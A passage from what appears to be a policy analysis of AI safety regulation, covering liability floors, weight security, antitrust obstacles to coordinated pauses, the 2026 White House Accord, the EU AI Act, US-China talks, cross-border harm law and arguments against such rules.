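| 0.6 for the developer, 1.3 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

In this example, a floor below 0.75 for the specialist changes nothing, one between 0.75 and 1 lowers safety, and one slightly above 1 raises it. Floors for both companies can leave both better off, because each would gain if the other did more and the law requires both to do more.

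Tsoy does not find that a weak rule backfires, and attributes Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, which assumes perfect enforcement, a floor for the firms never reduces the provider's investment, but a low floor for the provider alone may achieve nothing because the firms again cut back. Both models still suggest that a rule for only one part of the supply chain can achieve less than expected. For misuse, the floor has to cover the developer in any case, since an attacker who uses the model directly never deals with the specialist.

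### Rules on access and security

Charges and floors don't affect a criminal who already has a copy of the model. Security rules, such as requirements to protect model weights from theft, are meant to keep criminals from getting one. If a thief had published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview when GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model, the best model available to attackers could have become almost three times as capable, by CAISI's scores. The benefit of good security shrank once GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, so these rules mostly delay attackers' access to such capabilities.

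Access rules decide who may use a closed model and for what, and can give defenders a head start. CNAS suggests attaching safety and security conditions to approvals for new AI data centres, and using export controls on chips to slow Chinese frontier development. Chip controls affect every use of computing power, including safety research. They also give Chinese developers no reason to guard the models they still build.

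### Speed limits and competition law

If American developers agreed among themselves to limit how fast they advance AI, they might break competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers a plan under which developers would tell each other when a model fails a safety test and all pause until they have dealt with the danger. This might be the most useful form of cooperation, but a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output. Even OpenAI's charter might raise an antitrust problem. OpenAI promises in it to stop competing with and start assisting a careful project that comes close to building human-level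 AI before OpenAI does. The other project would presumably have to agree to the help, which could turn a one-sided promise into an agreement.

Joint testing and sharing of safety methods are easier to defend, but legal uncertainty may still discourage them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that legal worries may explain why they tested only models already on the market. Felstead adds that fear of an investigation can deter developers even when they would probably win the case.

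The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't cover a pause. Felstead proposes that Congress add a narrow exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from competition law when they share information about cyber threats. The two federal competition agencies could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

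Gan would distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A common limit on research speed would leave developers more computing power to serve customers, which doesn't look like an ordinary cartel. But customers would wait longer for better models, and Gan does not claim they would gain overall. If a government set the limit by law, developers would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem.

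### What do current arrangements bind?

No major arrangement in force at the end of 2026 limits how fast developers may advance AI. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The news agency ANI reports that Anthropic's unilateral commitment, which Altman promised to match, was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators may find dangers, but they don't change what a developer gains by being first.

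The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The six signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but they face no penalty for breaking these promises.

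The AI accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January deadline. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find.

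Gan objects that the Accord does not limit labs' speed. If its audits made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to their old speed. Racing labs would speed up in response, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent. Making the Accord's four promises compulsory would not change this, because none of them concerns speed. Audits may do more to reduce misuse, which depends heavily on whether safeguards work.

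The European Union's binding AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act as passed allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and it applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Felstead (2025) points out that such duties raise everyone's safety practices together, so a careful developer loses less by complying. They work less well against a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no European business to lose.

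The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Its aims include sharing good practice in testing models and setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At their November meeting, the two presidents also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Better testing could help Chinese developers adopt safeguards, and a quick warning could limit the damage from an attack. Neither measure would require developers to do less research or guard their models better, and President Trump has rejected any "globalist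 regulation" of AI.

### Who counts the harm abroad?

A national government can correct errors that hurt its own citizens, but in the three-country model it would have no reason to charge for capability research. The charge of 1 in the first example is due entirely to effects abroad.

Countries harmed by AI developed elsewhere can put conditions on access to their markets, as the EU does through its AI Act. This gives foreign developers a reason to consider harm to Europeans. But the Act requires them to address serious risks "at Union level", so an attack on a hospital in Kenya would be covered only if it also revealed a risk to Europe. Kenya could pass a similar law, but a developer might leave such a small market rather than comply.

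International law offers another basis for action. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms and forests across the border in the United States. An international tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000 and later set limits on the smelter's emissions. It held that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. Later cases widened this into a duty to take reasonable care that activities at home, including those of private companies, do not cause significant harm abroad.

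Applied to AI, such a duty could require a government to assess the harm a dangerous model could do abroad before its release, make the developer take reasonable precautions, and warn other countries about known threats. It would act mainly on safeguards, where developers do too little, so it is less likely than a charge to cut useful research too far. It would also protect countries that have no developer and whose markets are too small to give them bargaining power.

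Enforcing it would be hard. The smelter's fumes came from one chimney, but a cyberattack also involves a criminal, who may live in a third country and may have combined several models. The victim's government would have to show that the developer's government failed to take reasonable care. Also, an international court can usually hear a case only if both states accept its authority. Diplomatic pressure is therefore more likely than damages, at least at first.

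### The case against these rules

Critics suspect that large developers want safety rules because the rules would protect them from competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big US labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take some of their business. The danger could be real even if they have this motive, but the possibility is a reason to check who gains from the details of the rules. For example, a compliance cost of 20 million dollars a year is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in 20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that takes in 100 million.

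Several of the proposals above would favour incumbents. A speed limit that slows everyone equally preserves the current leaders' advantage. An insurer owned by the leading developers could make cover expensive for a newcomer, and a very large subsidy to one developer is meant to leave its rivals behind. A government can reduce the problem by exempting models that are too weak to do serious harm and by keeping incumbents from writing the tests. It can't exempt a small developer's capable model, since attackers could misuse it whatever the size of the company.

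Another objection is that restraint may let less careful developers take the lead. CNAS warns that pausing American progress until every risk is resolved could weaken the country's position against rivals. In the earlier example with different developers, each unit of research by the most careful developer benefits other countries by 6 and each unit by the least careful one harms them by 6, so every unit that shifts from the first to the second leaves them 12 worse off. This is a strong argument against limits that bind only careful developers, but a weaker one against a limit that binds both or against requiring better safeguards, which need not slow research much.

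Limits on open-weight models also harm countries without a frontier developer. Companies there can run these models cheaply on their own computers, adapt them to local languages and keep using them if a foreign government cuts off access to a closed model. Suppose each unit of frontier research brings such a country a safety benefit of 0.2 and misuse harm of 0.5, as before, and also 0.4 in other benefits from open-weight models. The country gains 0.1 overall. If a ban on publishing weights halved the misuse harm but removed the other benefits, the country would instead lose 0.05.

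A narrower rule could delay the release of weights only for models with unusually dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Countries without their own AI developer would still get the weaker models, which are enough for much everyday work, and their defenders would have longer to prepare. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was far too short for most hospitals to find and install fixes. A longer delay would help hospitals only if their own security teams could use the model in the meantime.
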